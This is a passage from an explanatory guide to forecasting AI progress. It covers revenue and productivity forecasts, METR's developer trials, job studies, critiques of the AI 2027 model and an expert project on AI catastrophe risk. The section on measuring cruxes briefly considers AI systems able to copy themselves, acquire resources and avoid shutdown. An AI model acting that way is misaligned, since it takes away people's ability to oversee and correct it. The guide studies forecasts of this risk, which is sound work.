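Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI calculates that the true figure was about $6.4 billion by the end of that year. The median forecast implied that revenue would grow 3.4-fold. Applying that growth to the correct starting figure gives $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for about 40% of the shortfall. The rest arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents were extrapolating from two- or threefold growth. Some respondents may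 also have confused annualised revenue with the total for the year, but few of their written explanations suggest this.

The same people overestimated public concern. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technological change as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did, up from roughly 0.4%. They were right that the share would rise, though some had expected job losses to push it far higher. The question also sets a high bar, because someone can worry a lot about AI and still name the cost of living.

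Applying the same discount for hype to every forecast would have improved the forecast of public concern but worsened the forecast of revenue. Revenue can also grow much faster than the number of users, because existing customers can spend more. Spending by the three companies' customers rose almost fivefold in 2025, while by Allen's count the share of American firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September.

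### METR's trials with software developers

METR's first trial is unusual because the researchers collected forecasts before they had a result. The 16 developers worked on large, mature open-source projects that they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before the random assignment, each developer listed real tasks, averaging about two hours, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's models from early 2025. They recorded their screens as they worked.

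Becker and colleagues also described the study's design to 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning, and offered them money for accurate predictions. The table shows how long each group predicted a task would take with AI if it takes 100 minutes without it.

| Forecast or result | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts, beforehand | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts, beforehand | 62 |
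| Developers, beforehand | 76 |
| Developers, afterwards | 80 |
| Measured | 119 |

The tasks took nearly twice as long as the experts predicted. After many hours of using the tools, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, so they could predict reasonably well which tasks would take longer, even though they couldn't tell whether AI was saving them time.

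The 95% interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so it could have been slight. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, they already knew their code very well, the projects were huge, the AI was unreliable (developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions), and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project works. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, which is a common objection to the study, but those who had were slowed down about as much, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. None of this applies to a beginner starting a small new program, and Becker and colleagues warned against generalising from their setting.

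METR's follow-up, which began in August 2025, had 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Its estimates have wide intervals, from 38% faster to 9% slower for returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for new ones. The estimates are also biased towards zero because some developers were unwilling to work without AI. One participant said of tasks that would take 20 hours by hand, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours." Another finished none of the tasks they had to do without AI. Some developers also worked on something else while an AI agent was running, which makes the time for any one task hard to define.

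If developers held back a modest number of tasks that AI would have shortened greatly, the true time saving could be more than double the estimate. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis, estimated a saving of 6% overall and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten most. Suppose developers held back one task in five, and AI would have halved the time on those. If all tasks were equally long, the true saving would be 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 15%. The share of tasks held back and the time saved on them are both guesses.

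METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. This may be because people use AI to do things quickly that they would not otherwise have bothered to do. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value. METR could inspect public work by two of the seven people who gave the most extreme answers, and it judged that both were exaggerating. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and keen AI users were probably more likely to reply.

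The respondents thought that AI had already multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025, when the first trial was measuring a slowdown. The trial studied different people doing different work, so its result doesn't prove the respondents wrong, but it does suggest that forecasters should treat reported gains as evidence that people like the tools. Subtracting the trial's gap of about 40 percentage points from every such report would go too far, because the gap comes from 16 people using tools that are now old.

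### Jobs and growth

In a 2025 paper, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys to employers' records in Denmark to measure how AI chatbots affected pay and hours. The study covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect. They compared changes in earnings and hours between workers who started using chatbots and those who didn't, and also used differences in whether employers encouraged chatbot use. They found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%. Users saved about 3% of their time on average, but little of that saving led to higher pay.

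A finding of no effect this precise is informative. But the surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents were widely used, and employers may take years to change how many people they hire.

American evidence on jobs also shows little overall effect. SIEPR reports that unemployment has risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. When the Census Bureau asked firms whether AI had changed their total employment, 94.6% reported no change in the winter of 2023–24 and 95.7% two years later. Firms that reported a change were split almost evenly between more jobs and fewer.

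Young workers may be an exception. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations fell 13% relative to other workers after ChatGPT's launch. The decline began around 2022, when AI could do little and interest rates were rising quickly. After the researchers controlled for factors such as interest rates, the decline became noticeable only in 2024, a more plausible date for an effect of AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI.

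In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years. That period doesn't end until 2030, so the lack of an effect so far is only weak evidence against the forecast. An effect that large would probably start among a few groups of workers, and the decline in employment among young workers might be the start of one.

Economists expect much milder effects. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a project of the Forecasting Research Institute and several universities, surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public about the American economy in 2030 and 2050. The median forecast in every group was 2.5% annual growth, compared with 2.0% in typical official and private medium-run forecasts. Yet economists on average gave a 61% chance of at least "moderate" AI progress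 by 2030. In the moderate scenario, AI could handle almost any freelance programming job that would take an experienced person five days.

Respondents also made forecasts assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work by 2030. Under that assumption, economists expected growth of 3.5%, and expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. About half of that fall, or roughly 10 million jobs, would be due to AI.

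Because everyone considered the same scenarios, Karger and colleagues could separate disagreement about AI from disagreement about the economy. Most of the experts' disagreement about the long run remained even when they assumed the same level of AI capability, so better capability forecasts would leave most of it unresolved. Published models vary just as widely. Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate between 0.5 and 1.3. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, and economists have no record of predicting the effects of a technology like the one in the rapid scenario.

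### Why the errors differ, and how to correct for them

A capability forecast comes true when one system succeeds once under test conditions, but adoption usually requires the system to be reliable enough that people can stop checking it. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With AI, it takes 25 minutes to prompt the tool and check the result, plus another 60 whenever the result is unusable. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time, the average is 25 + 0.6 × 60 = 61 minutes, so the tool saves no time. At 67% the average falls to 45 minutes, and at 95% to 28. Steady progress on a benchmark can therefore have no economic effect for years and then suddenly have a large one. This may partly explain why the developers METR studied lost time in early 2025 and seem to have gained it later.

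Regulation and reorganisation add delays that benchmarks don't measure. A robotaxi company needs permission in each place where it operates, and one serious accident can shut the service down. A hospital has to decide who is liable for a missed tumour before it can let software read scans alone. According to SIEPR, firms that bought computers in the 1980s saw little benefit until the late 1990s, after they had retrained staff and changed how they worked. A worker can start using a chatbot without any of this, which helps explain why surveys find a larger share of workers than of firms using AI.

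Falling costs, by contrast, make AI worthwhile for uses that were too expensive a year earlier. They can raise total spending if use grows faster than prices fall. They can also protect jobs when cheaper work leads customers to order more of it, as with radiologists.

These records support different corrections. For a service that needs regulators' approval and physical equipment, a forecaster can start by at least doubling the wait that the company's leader announces, and should leave a substantial chance, perhaps two in five, that the company never delivers. Those numbers come from five hand-picked companies, so evidence about the particular service should quickly outweigh them. Forecasts of the share of firms that will use AI in six months need no correction if they are based on the firms' own plans. For AI companies' revenue, forecasters should update the starting figure and then allow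 for growth well above the usual extrapolation, though one year's miss is too little evidence for a fixed multiplier.

Forecasts of output and jobs over the next year or two should start close to no measurable change for a typical firm, with a wide range for unusual ones. The firm considering the coding assistant is unusual because its staff write software all day and would use the tool for far more than 1.5 hours a week. Its forecaster can be nearly certain that the developers will use the assistant and fairly confident that they will report large gains. Neither forecast is much evidence of whether output will rise by 10%, so the forecaster needs a separate probability for that.

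## Testing a forecast by having others look for its faults

After allowing for publication bias and newer tools, the firm's forecaster gave the coding assistant a 62% chance of raising output by at least 10%. The forecaster assumed an average gain of 13%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across firms. Each step seemed reasonable to the forecaster, who may therefore miss the mistakes when rereading the work. Red-teaming a forecast means assigning other people to find its faults before anyone relies on it.

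### Running a red team

The forecaster first writes down the exact question, the probability and the reasons for it, because an unwritten claim tends to shift as soon as someone criticizes it. The critics get the data and the spreadsheet or code as well as the write-up, because they can't find a wrong formula in a summary. They then look for faults in the wording of the question, the sources, the arithmetic and the trend, and for missing scenarios, taking each in turn. Critics who can comment on anything will probably argue about the trend, because that is more interesting than checking formulas.

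Each objection needs two numbers, which are the forecast if the objection is right and the chance that it is right. If that chance is q, the revised forecast is a weighted average:

revised forecast = q × (forecast if the objection is right) + (1 − q) × (current forecast)

The table is an invented log for the coding assistant. Each row starts from the forecast in the row above.

| Part attacked | Objection | Forecast if right | Chance it is right | Revised forecast |
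|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Output" includes work the assistant can't speed up | 5% | 0%, after asking the firm | 62% |
| Sources | Two studies used the same developers, so results vary more between firms than they seem to | 60% | 100% | 60% |
| Arithmetic | None | – | – | 60% |
| Trend | Newer tools add 8 points to the gain, not 5 | 69% | 50% | 65% |
| Missing scenario | A security review keeps the assistant out of use all year | 0% | 10% | 58% |

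The wording objection could have changed the forecast most. If developers spend 40% of their time on work the assistant speeds up, their output on that work would have to rise by 29% to raise their total output by 10%. The forecaster asked the firm, which said it would count only coding tasks, so the objection changed nothing. The critic of the trend argued for a higher number, as critics should be free to do. The forecast fell by only four points, but the log shows that several larger changes were possible. Anyone who learns more about the security review can use the log to see which number to change.

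### Imagining failure and considering the opposite

A forecaster can do some of this without a red team. In a pre-mortem, a technique developed by the psychologist Gary Klein, people imagine that a plan has already failed, and each writes down why. For the coding assistant, they would imagine that a year has passed and output has risen by 2%. Forecasts can also be too low, so the exercise is worth repeating with a gain of 30%.

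"Consider the opposite" is a smaller exercise than a pre-mortem. After reading a favourable study, the forecaster asks whether the same methods would have seemed as convincing if the result had been unfavourable. This takes one person a minute and suits weighing a single piece of evidence. A pre-mortem is better once the forecast is complete, when the main worry is a scenario nobody has thought of. It works best with people who have seen similar projects go wrong.

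In 1984, Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston tested ways to make people judge evidence more evenly. Students who supported or opposed the death penalty read two studies, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students in this situation usually find more fault with the study that contradicts their view, and the two sides end up disagreeing more than before. Asking them to be as fair and unbiased as possible didn't help. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers asked them to consider, at each step, whether they would have judged the same study the same way if it had found the opposite. The experiment didn't measure whether students reached the right answer.

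The evidence for pre-mortems is weaker than its reputation suggests. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington asked people to explain events that were either certain or uncertain, and either past or future. People gave longer explanations, with more concrete incidents, when they took the event as certain. Whether it was past or future made little difference. Klein later wrote in *Harvard Business Review* that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But Mitchell and her colleagues didn't check whether the explanations were correct.

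Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins ran a more direct test in 2010. They gave 178 people a plan for handling a flu epidemic and assigned them to a pre-mortem, a general critique, a list of drawbacks, a list of pros and cons, or no exercise. The pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan most. Klein has an interest in that result, but the larger problem is that nobody carried out the plan, so the study couldn't show whether the drop in confidence made people more accurate or, if the plan was good, less accurate.

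### Who should do the criticizing

Charlan Nemeth and colleagues compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates, who argue against a view because they were told to. In an experiment published in 2001, groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions than groups with any of three kinds of devil's advocate. In a related experiment, a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for what they already believed. The firm's forecaster would therefore do better to recruit a developer who gave up on the assistant than to ask a fan to play the sceptic. The researchers scored ideas and solutions, though, not forecasts.

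Intelligence agencies teach a more formal method, the "analysis of competing hypotheses", in which an analyst draws a grid of every hypothesis against every piece of evidence, marks where they conflict, and favours the hypothesis with the fewest conflicts. David Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami (2018) tested it by giving 50 intelligence analysts a problem with known correct probabilities. Half had just been trained in the method and used it, and they were slightly less accurate than the rest. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100%, then averaging across analysts, cut the average error by 61%. The grid may have failed to help because it records whether evidence fits a hypothesis but not how much more likely the evidence is under one hypothesis than another (the likelihood ratio).

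There is little evidence on whether any of these techniques improves forecasts of real events. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig (2009) asked students to guess the dates of historical events, then to assume that the guess was wrong and make another. Averaging the two guesses reduced the error by roughly 4%, while guessing twice without that assumption gained almost nothing. In the Good Judgment Project, a set of forecasting tournaments with random assignment, less than an hour of training improved Brier scores by 6% to 11%. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that teams in the project consistently beat individuals. But training and teamwork include much more than criticism, so nobody knows how much a red team alone would improve a Brier score. The best reason to use one is that outside readers have found serious mistakes in prominent AI forecasts.

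### A share of panelists reported as a probability

In 2025, LEAP's first survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance.

The survey asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. LEAP's report treated the answers as the probability of each scenario, which is like reading a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote as a 55% chance of winning. One outside reader noticed the mistake, and another worked out how much it could matter.

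Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks that 90% of panelists would choose "rapid" if it happened and 20% would choose it if it didn't. The share the expert should expect is:

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

LEAP scored answers by their squared error, so this expert's best answer would be 36%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes. An expert with the same view of the panel who answered 23%, the published figure, would believe that rapid progress had only a 4% chance. If the expert thought that nobody would choose "rapid" by mistake, the same answer would imply a 26% chance.

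The institute corrected its text within weeks to describe 23% as the expected share of panelists. It couldn't recover the missing probabilities, and at least one respondent has admitted misreading the question, so the answers probably mix different readings of it. A forecaster who had used 23% as the experts' probability should now treat that probability as anywhere from about 4% to 26%, and rely more on other evidence.

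The institute had good reason to ask for forecasts of the panel's answer, because anyone can count the panelists' votes in 2030, but people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". The institute also pointed out that each of the five main findings in its report rested on several pieces of evidence. The critics suggested also asking for a plain probability, which would solve the problem but make the survey longer.

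Another objection was that even the slow scenario had AI completing about half of freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, so respondents who expected less had no suitable option. The institute kept the design, replying that these respondents could still choose the closest match and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This reply answers the objection, but it also suggests that respondents understood the scenarios very differently.

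### The model behind *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* forecasters published their timeline model and code, and offered to pay people who found mistakes. The blogger and computational physicist titotal, who also did the arithmetic on LEAP's question, examined much of the model line by line in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025).

The model estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do all the coding its best engineers do, much faster and more cheaply. The simpler version started from METR's finding that AI could complete 15-minute tasks with 80% success. It then projected when that task length would reach a threshold, which one forecaster put at six weeks and another at ten years. It placed slightly less than half the weight on a curve where each doubling of task length takes 10% less time than the one before. The model then allowed for AI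 speeding up AI research.

titotal's main objection was to that curve. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next 4.05, and so on, so the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The curve therefore reaches an infinite task length after 45 months even if it starts from 15 nanoseconds. The date also depends heavily on the 10% figure, which the original model treated as exactly known. At 8%, the curve would take 56 months.

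In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters argued that an AI limited to 15-nanosecond tasks would also take longer to double that length, so changing only the starting length makes no sense. This answers the objection about nanoseconds well, but it doesn't explain the 10%. An update to the model, public by June 2025, gave that figure a range.

The forecasters also defended the shape of the curve. They argued that an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has no maximum task length, and that a trend with constant doubling times never reaches that point, so doublings must eventually speed up. titotal doubts that an infinite task length is meaningful. Even if it is, the argument doesn't show that the speed-up comes before a superhuman coder, or that it is 10% per doubling. One of the forecasters, Eli Lifland, estimated the difficulty of successive doublings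 without seeing what his answers implied, and found the curve too aggressive for short tasks. The forecasters still decided that they had given accelerating growth too little weight, the opposite of what titotal had wanted.

Running the model backwards was more productive. The model assumed that AI was making research 1.1 times as fast in early 2025 and would make it 8.5 times as fast by the time a superhuman coder existed. When titotal extended the calculation back to 2022, the multiplier fell to about 0.6, which would mean AI tools had been slowing research down. But one of the forecasters estimated that the tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

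The cause was a bug in how the code averaged two multipliers. For the point halfway to a superhuman coder, it used their geometric mean, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Lifland had meant to average only the gains above 1 in this way, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87. Research therefore sped up too early in the model, and fixing this alone made the median date nine months later. The fix also made the accelerating curve fit past data much better, though the forecasters admit that this was partly luck because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

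titotal also found that a widely shared graph of the forecast didn't come from the model. Its caption described doublings that got 15% easier each time instead of 10%. The forecasters later discovered that a coding error had also made the graph's curve too high for 2025. They apologised, redrew it and labelled it more clearly. That error is why 2025's progress looked slow against the graph when the AI Futures Project graded it, though it matched the model.

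The more complicated version of the model began with a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. titotal found that the code never used this curve and relied on dates the forecasters had chosen themselves. They replied that the curve had informed their choices, made this clearer in the write-up, and dropped RE-Bench from their next model. Critics' work needs checking too, since titotal wrongly claimed that the write-up omitted those dates and corrected this when the forecasters objected.

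Fixing bugs could not resolve titotal's objection that the data were too thin. titotal fitted two different three-parameter curves to METR's only 11 data points about equally well, yet by 2030 one predicted an infinite task length and the other a few months. Six curves with plausible justifications put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never. The forecasters liked this part of the critique, but argued that a flawed model combined with judgement is better than judgement alone. That is reasonable if the final forecast is much less certain than the model, and Lifland's overall estimate was later than the model's.

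titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, each received $500. Fixing everything they had found, along with a few smaller problems, moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to November 2029 under Lifland's assumptions. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%. When the critique first appeared, Lifland had written that it wasn't strong enough to move the forecasters' overall median significantly, and later edited the comment to say that it might. It is hard to tell how much an objection matters before rerunning the numbers.

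Having several critics also helps. *The practical value of flawed models* describes a reader who had earlier looked at the same code. That reader distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed how strange the curve was and many of the other faults. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* praises titotal's work but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data.

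Removing an error doesn't guarantee a better forecast, because two errors can cancel out. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports better modelling and slightly earlier dates, and AI progress has since sped up, so August 2027 may prove more accurate than November 2029. The forecasters were still right to fix the bug, because they couldn't have known which other errors it was offsetting.

### Were superforecasters "bullish"?

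Critics can also test a summary of a forecast. In February 2026, LEAP published forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test of forecasting accuracy. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The institute's blog post called superforecasters "the most bullish group" on automated forecasting.

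Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that many who gave early dates also thought beating the benchmark wouldn't mean much. The superforecasters' score came from 2024, and AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment. Many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, which suit machines. New systems enter every two weeks, and one could pass by luck. If 20 slightly inferior systems each had an independent 5% chance of passing, there would be a 64% chance that at least one would pass.

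Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but anyone can check these points against the full report. Good Judgment is right that the blog post left out reasons readers needed. Its complaint is a little unfair, because the post did mention that people debated the achievement's significance, and superforecasters did give the earliest date. The objection doesn't change the 2028 forecast for a benchmark score, but it makes that forecast much weaker evidence of when AI will replace a team of superforecasters.

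A few months later, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. For the best of them, made by Cassi AI, the p-value was 0.41, so the data gave no good reason to reject equal accuracy, though they didn't prove it. The result suggests that even 2028 was too late for the benchmark. A reader who had moved the date later in response to Good Judgment's criticisms would have made the forecast worse.

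Good Judgment replied that the superforecasters in 2024 had worked largely alone and made few updates, unlike its own teams. It also noted that an earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices the model had been shown, so newer systems might be copying the market too. These are good reasons to doubt that AI can match a team. Its example of superior human judgement is less persuasive. Before the US Federal Reserve's meeting in September 2025, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. The cut happened, but a forecast of 92% would have scored only 0.006 worse on the Brier scale.

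The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Until there are results, a forecaster should keep one probability that AI will match the old score and a lower one that it will beat a live team on questions that clients ask.

### How red-teaming goes wrong

Critics who use the forecaster's sources tend to repeat the forecaster's mistakes, so at least one critic should get only the question and find their own evidence before seeing the forecast. If several critics point out the same fault in different words, the forecaster should adjust for it only once.

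Rewards can bias the critics too. If a firm pays for every doubt, it will get many, and most will push the forecast the same way. On AI capabilities, that would often have made forecasts worse in recent years. Paying for mistakes that anyone can verify, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did, is safer. Critics can also give their own probabilities and be scored on them. Suppose the forecaster says 58% and a critic says 30%. If the assistant succeeds, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.18 and the critic's is 0.49. If it fails, the forecaster's is 0.34 and the critic's is 0.09. titotal declined to offer an alternative model, which was honest about the uncertainty but leaves no rival forecast to score.

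Perhaps the most common failure is to accept an objection and change nothing. A forecaster thanks the critic, adds a sentence about limitations and publishes the same 62%. Keeping the number is sometimes correct, because the original range already allowed for the problem or because the problem could push the result either way. The log should then give that reason beside the number. If the critic still says 30%, the log will show which assumptions the two disagree about, and they can discuss those first.

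## Forecasting together with people who disagree

The forecaster now gives the coding assistant a 58% chance of raising output by 10%, and the critic still says 30%. They could agree on what evidence would change each of their minds and collect it together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this adversarial collaboration and proposed it as an alternative to the usual academic quarrel of critique, reply and rejoinder, in which hardly anyone concedes a point.

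### The rules of an adversarial collaboration

In 2001 Barbara Mellers, Ralph Hertwig and Kahneman published a protocol and tried it on a dispute between Hertwig and Kahneman. When people read a description of a woman who sounds like a feminist, they often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This can't be true, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hertwig believed that the error disappears when people instead estimate how many of 100 such women fit each label. Kahneman doubted it, and Mellers acted as arbiter.

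Under the protocol, the two sides first agree on a study that could count against either of them. Before it starts, each side says which results would change its mind, at least a little, and how it would interpret a result it doesn't expect. The arbiter writes this down, because people misremember their own predictions. Everyone accepts in advance that the first study will be inconclusive, and each side may propose a follow-up. The arbiter controls the data and may publish with only one side if the other pulls out. Otherwise they all sign a single paper, which includes separate discussions of a fixed length if the two sides still disagree. Hertwig and Kahneman needed the rule about separate discussions, because after three experiments they still disagreed about what the results meant.

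In an adversarial collaboration, opponents jointly design the decisive tests, so the results can count against either side's forecast, as Mellers, Yuan and colleagues explain in *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*. In a debate, each side picks its own evidence to persuade an audience, and neither has to say what would count against its view. A red team attacks one forecast and doesn't have to offer another.

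A joint test is particularly useful when the two sides read different things. For example, the forecaster might mostly read vendors' case studies, while the critic mostly reads METR's first trial. Each may be right about what they have read, but neither has a fair sample. The test gives both the same new evidence, which neither side chose alone.

*The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which comes from an adversarial collaboration between theories of consciousness, warns that searching for experiments on which every theory makes a prediction can lead to peripheral questions. Adversarial collaboration is also easier when a test can start right away. *An adversarial collaboration on the rigidity* (2025), for example, tested three rival hypotheses about political ideology and rigid beliefs in two studies with 6,181 people, but nobody can run an experiment on whether AI will cause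 a catastrophe by 2100.

### The 2023 project on AI catastrophe

The XPT had already shown how hard it is to change minds on that question. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants argued for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither side changed the other's views much. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Some readers objected that the tournament covered too many subjects and included too few people who could argue well that AI poses a risk.

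The Forecasting Research Institute therefore tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and AI as the only subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI worked together for eight weeks. The sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT and given good reasons. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Both groups considered whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

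Participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each sceptic had a call with someone from the other group. On these calls they summarized each other's views and then looked for cruxes. Moderators sat in on about 35 of the calls. The table shows each group's median answers.

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
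| AI catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes at least one very bad outcome within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Even the small movement in the headline forecasts had little to do with the discussions. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of these said governments and the public had reacted to AI more seriously after the release of GPT-4 than they had expected. The sceptics' median rose slightly, but their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%. There was no control group, so nobody knows how the forecasts would have changed without the project.

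The two groups agreed more about the next thousand years. The "very bad outcomes" in the table include extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. The concerned group gave a 35% chance of one of these before 2100 and 4% for the rest of the millennium. The sceptics gave 7.6% before 2100, 12% in the following century and 20% after that. Much of the dispute is therefore about when AI will become dangerous. But the closeness of 30% and 40% is weak evidence of agreement. The sceptics' three figures add up to about 40%, not the 30% in the table, and nobody has a record of forecasting a thousand years ahead.

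The project was funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation that pays for a lot of work on AI risk. Its staff recommended some of the concerned participants, and a panel of its researchers would rule on whether AI had caused a catastrophe. The organisers asked the sceptics to read essays by Holden Karnofsky, one of the foundation's founders, and other material that its staff had recommended. Most sceptics also attended three sessions with experts on AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues describe no matching list of sceptical reading for the concerned group. A funder worried about AI would probably have wanted the sceptics to be persuaded, so the finding that they weren't is more credible than the opposite result would have been.

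### Measuring a crux

The participants and organisers thought of about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. Participants considered 33 of these for about ten minutes each and four questions for about an hour each. For every question, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the chance of catastrophe if the answer was yes. Those estimates and their overall forecast imply a chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

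The value of information is the amount by which the answer to a question would reduce one person's uncertainty, on average. Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, write it in terms of entropy, H, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 when a probability is 0% or 100% and 1 when it is 50%:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

value of information = H(p) − [q × H(p if yes) + (1 − q) × H(p if no)]

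Here p is the person's current probability of catastrophe, and q is the probability they give to a "yes" answer. A question that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would have a value of H(p), so we can state the value of any real question as a share of that maximum.

According to Dai and colleagues, Rosenberg's team chose this measure because a likelihood ratio doesn't depend on how probable the crux is. For example, the median sceptic would raise their estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two disasters by 2030, the second worse than the first. But the sceptics gave such a pair of disasters a 0.25% chance, so they would probably learn almost nothing by waiting to see whether it happens.

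The value of discrimination is the amount by which the answer would narrow a disagreement between two people. Rosenberg and colleagues measure the disagreement by how much each person's forecast would improve, on a logarithmic score, if they adopted the other's view and the other was right. For two probabilities a and b, this works out as:

disagreement = (a − b) × log₁₀ (odds of a / odds of b)

A question's value of discrimination is how much two people disagree now minus how much they would disagree, on average, after learning the answer. If it is negative, they will probably disagree more once they know the answer.

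The strongest crux was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI could make workable plans to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. In one typical pair, Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of this conclusion at 15%, and Yael, who was concerned, put it at 31.5% (both names are aliases).

| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
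| Now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

For Yael, the value of information is:

0.7763 − (0.315 × 0.8873 + 0.685 × 0.7098) = 0.0106

This is 1.4% of what a perfect question would be worth to Yael. For Blake, the share is only about 0.01%.

Rosenberg and colleagues calculate the value of discrimination by taking the geometric mean of the odds that Blake and Yael give to a "yes", which produces a 22.2% chance. The disagreement is 0.493 now and would be 0.696 after a "yes" or 0.401 after a "no". The expected disagreement afterwards is 0.222 × 0.696 + 0.778 × 0.401, or about 0.466, so this crux should reduce the disagreement by about 5%. In percentage points, the gap between Blake and Yael falls from 22.7 to 21.7 on average. Rosenberg and colleagues give 21.48, apparently because they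 subtracted 5.35% from the gap in points.

If METR found these abilities, the gap between Blake and Yael would grow to 30 points. It would shrink only if METR didn't find them, and then because Yael became less worried, not because both moved toward each other. By Yael's own estimates, the average gap wouldn't change, since people who expect to lower their forecast should already have lowered it, and Blake hardly moves either way. The expected narrowing of 5% comes from giving weight to Blake's lower estimate of the chance that METR finds these abilities.

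A good crux is therefore a question to which the two people expect different answers, and whose answer would change at least one person's forecast a lot. In another pair, Flint gave the METR question a 1% chance of a "yes" and Riley gave it 55%. For them, the answer would close 23% of the gap.

### Why a question can matter to only one side

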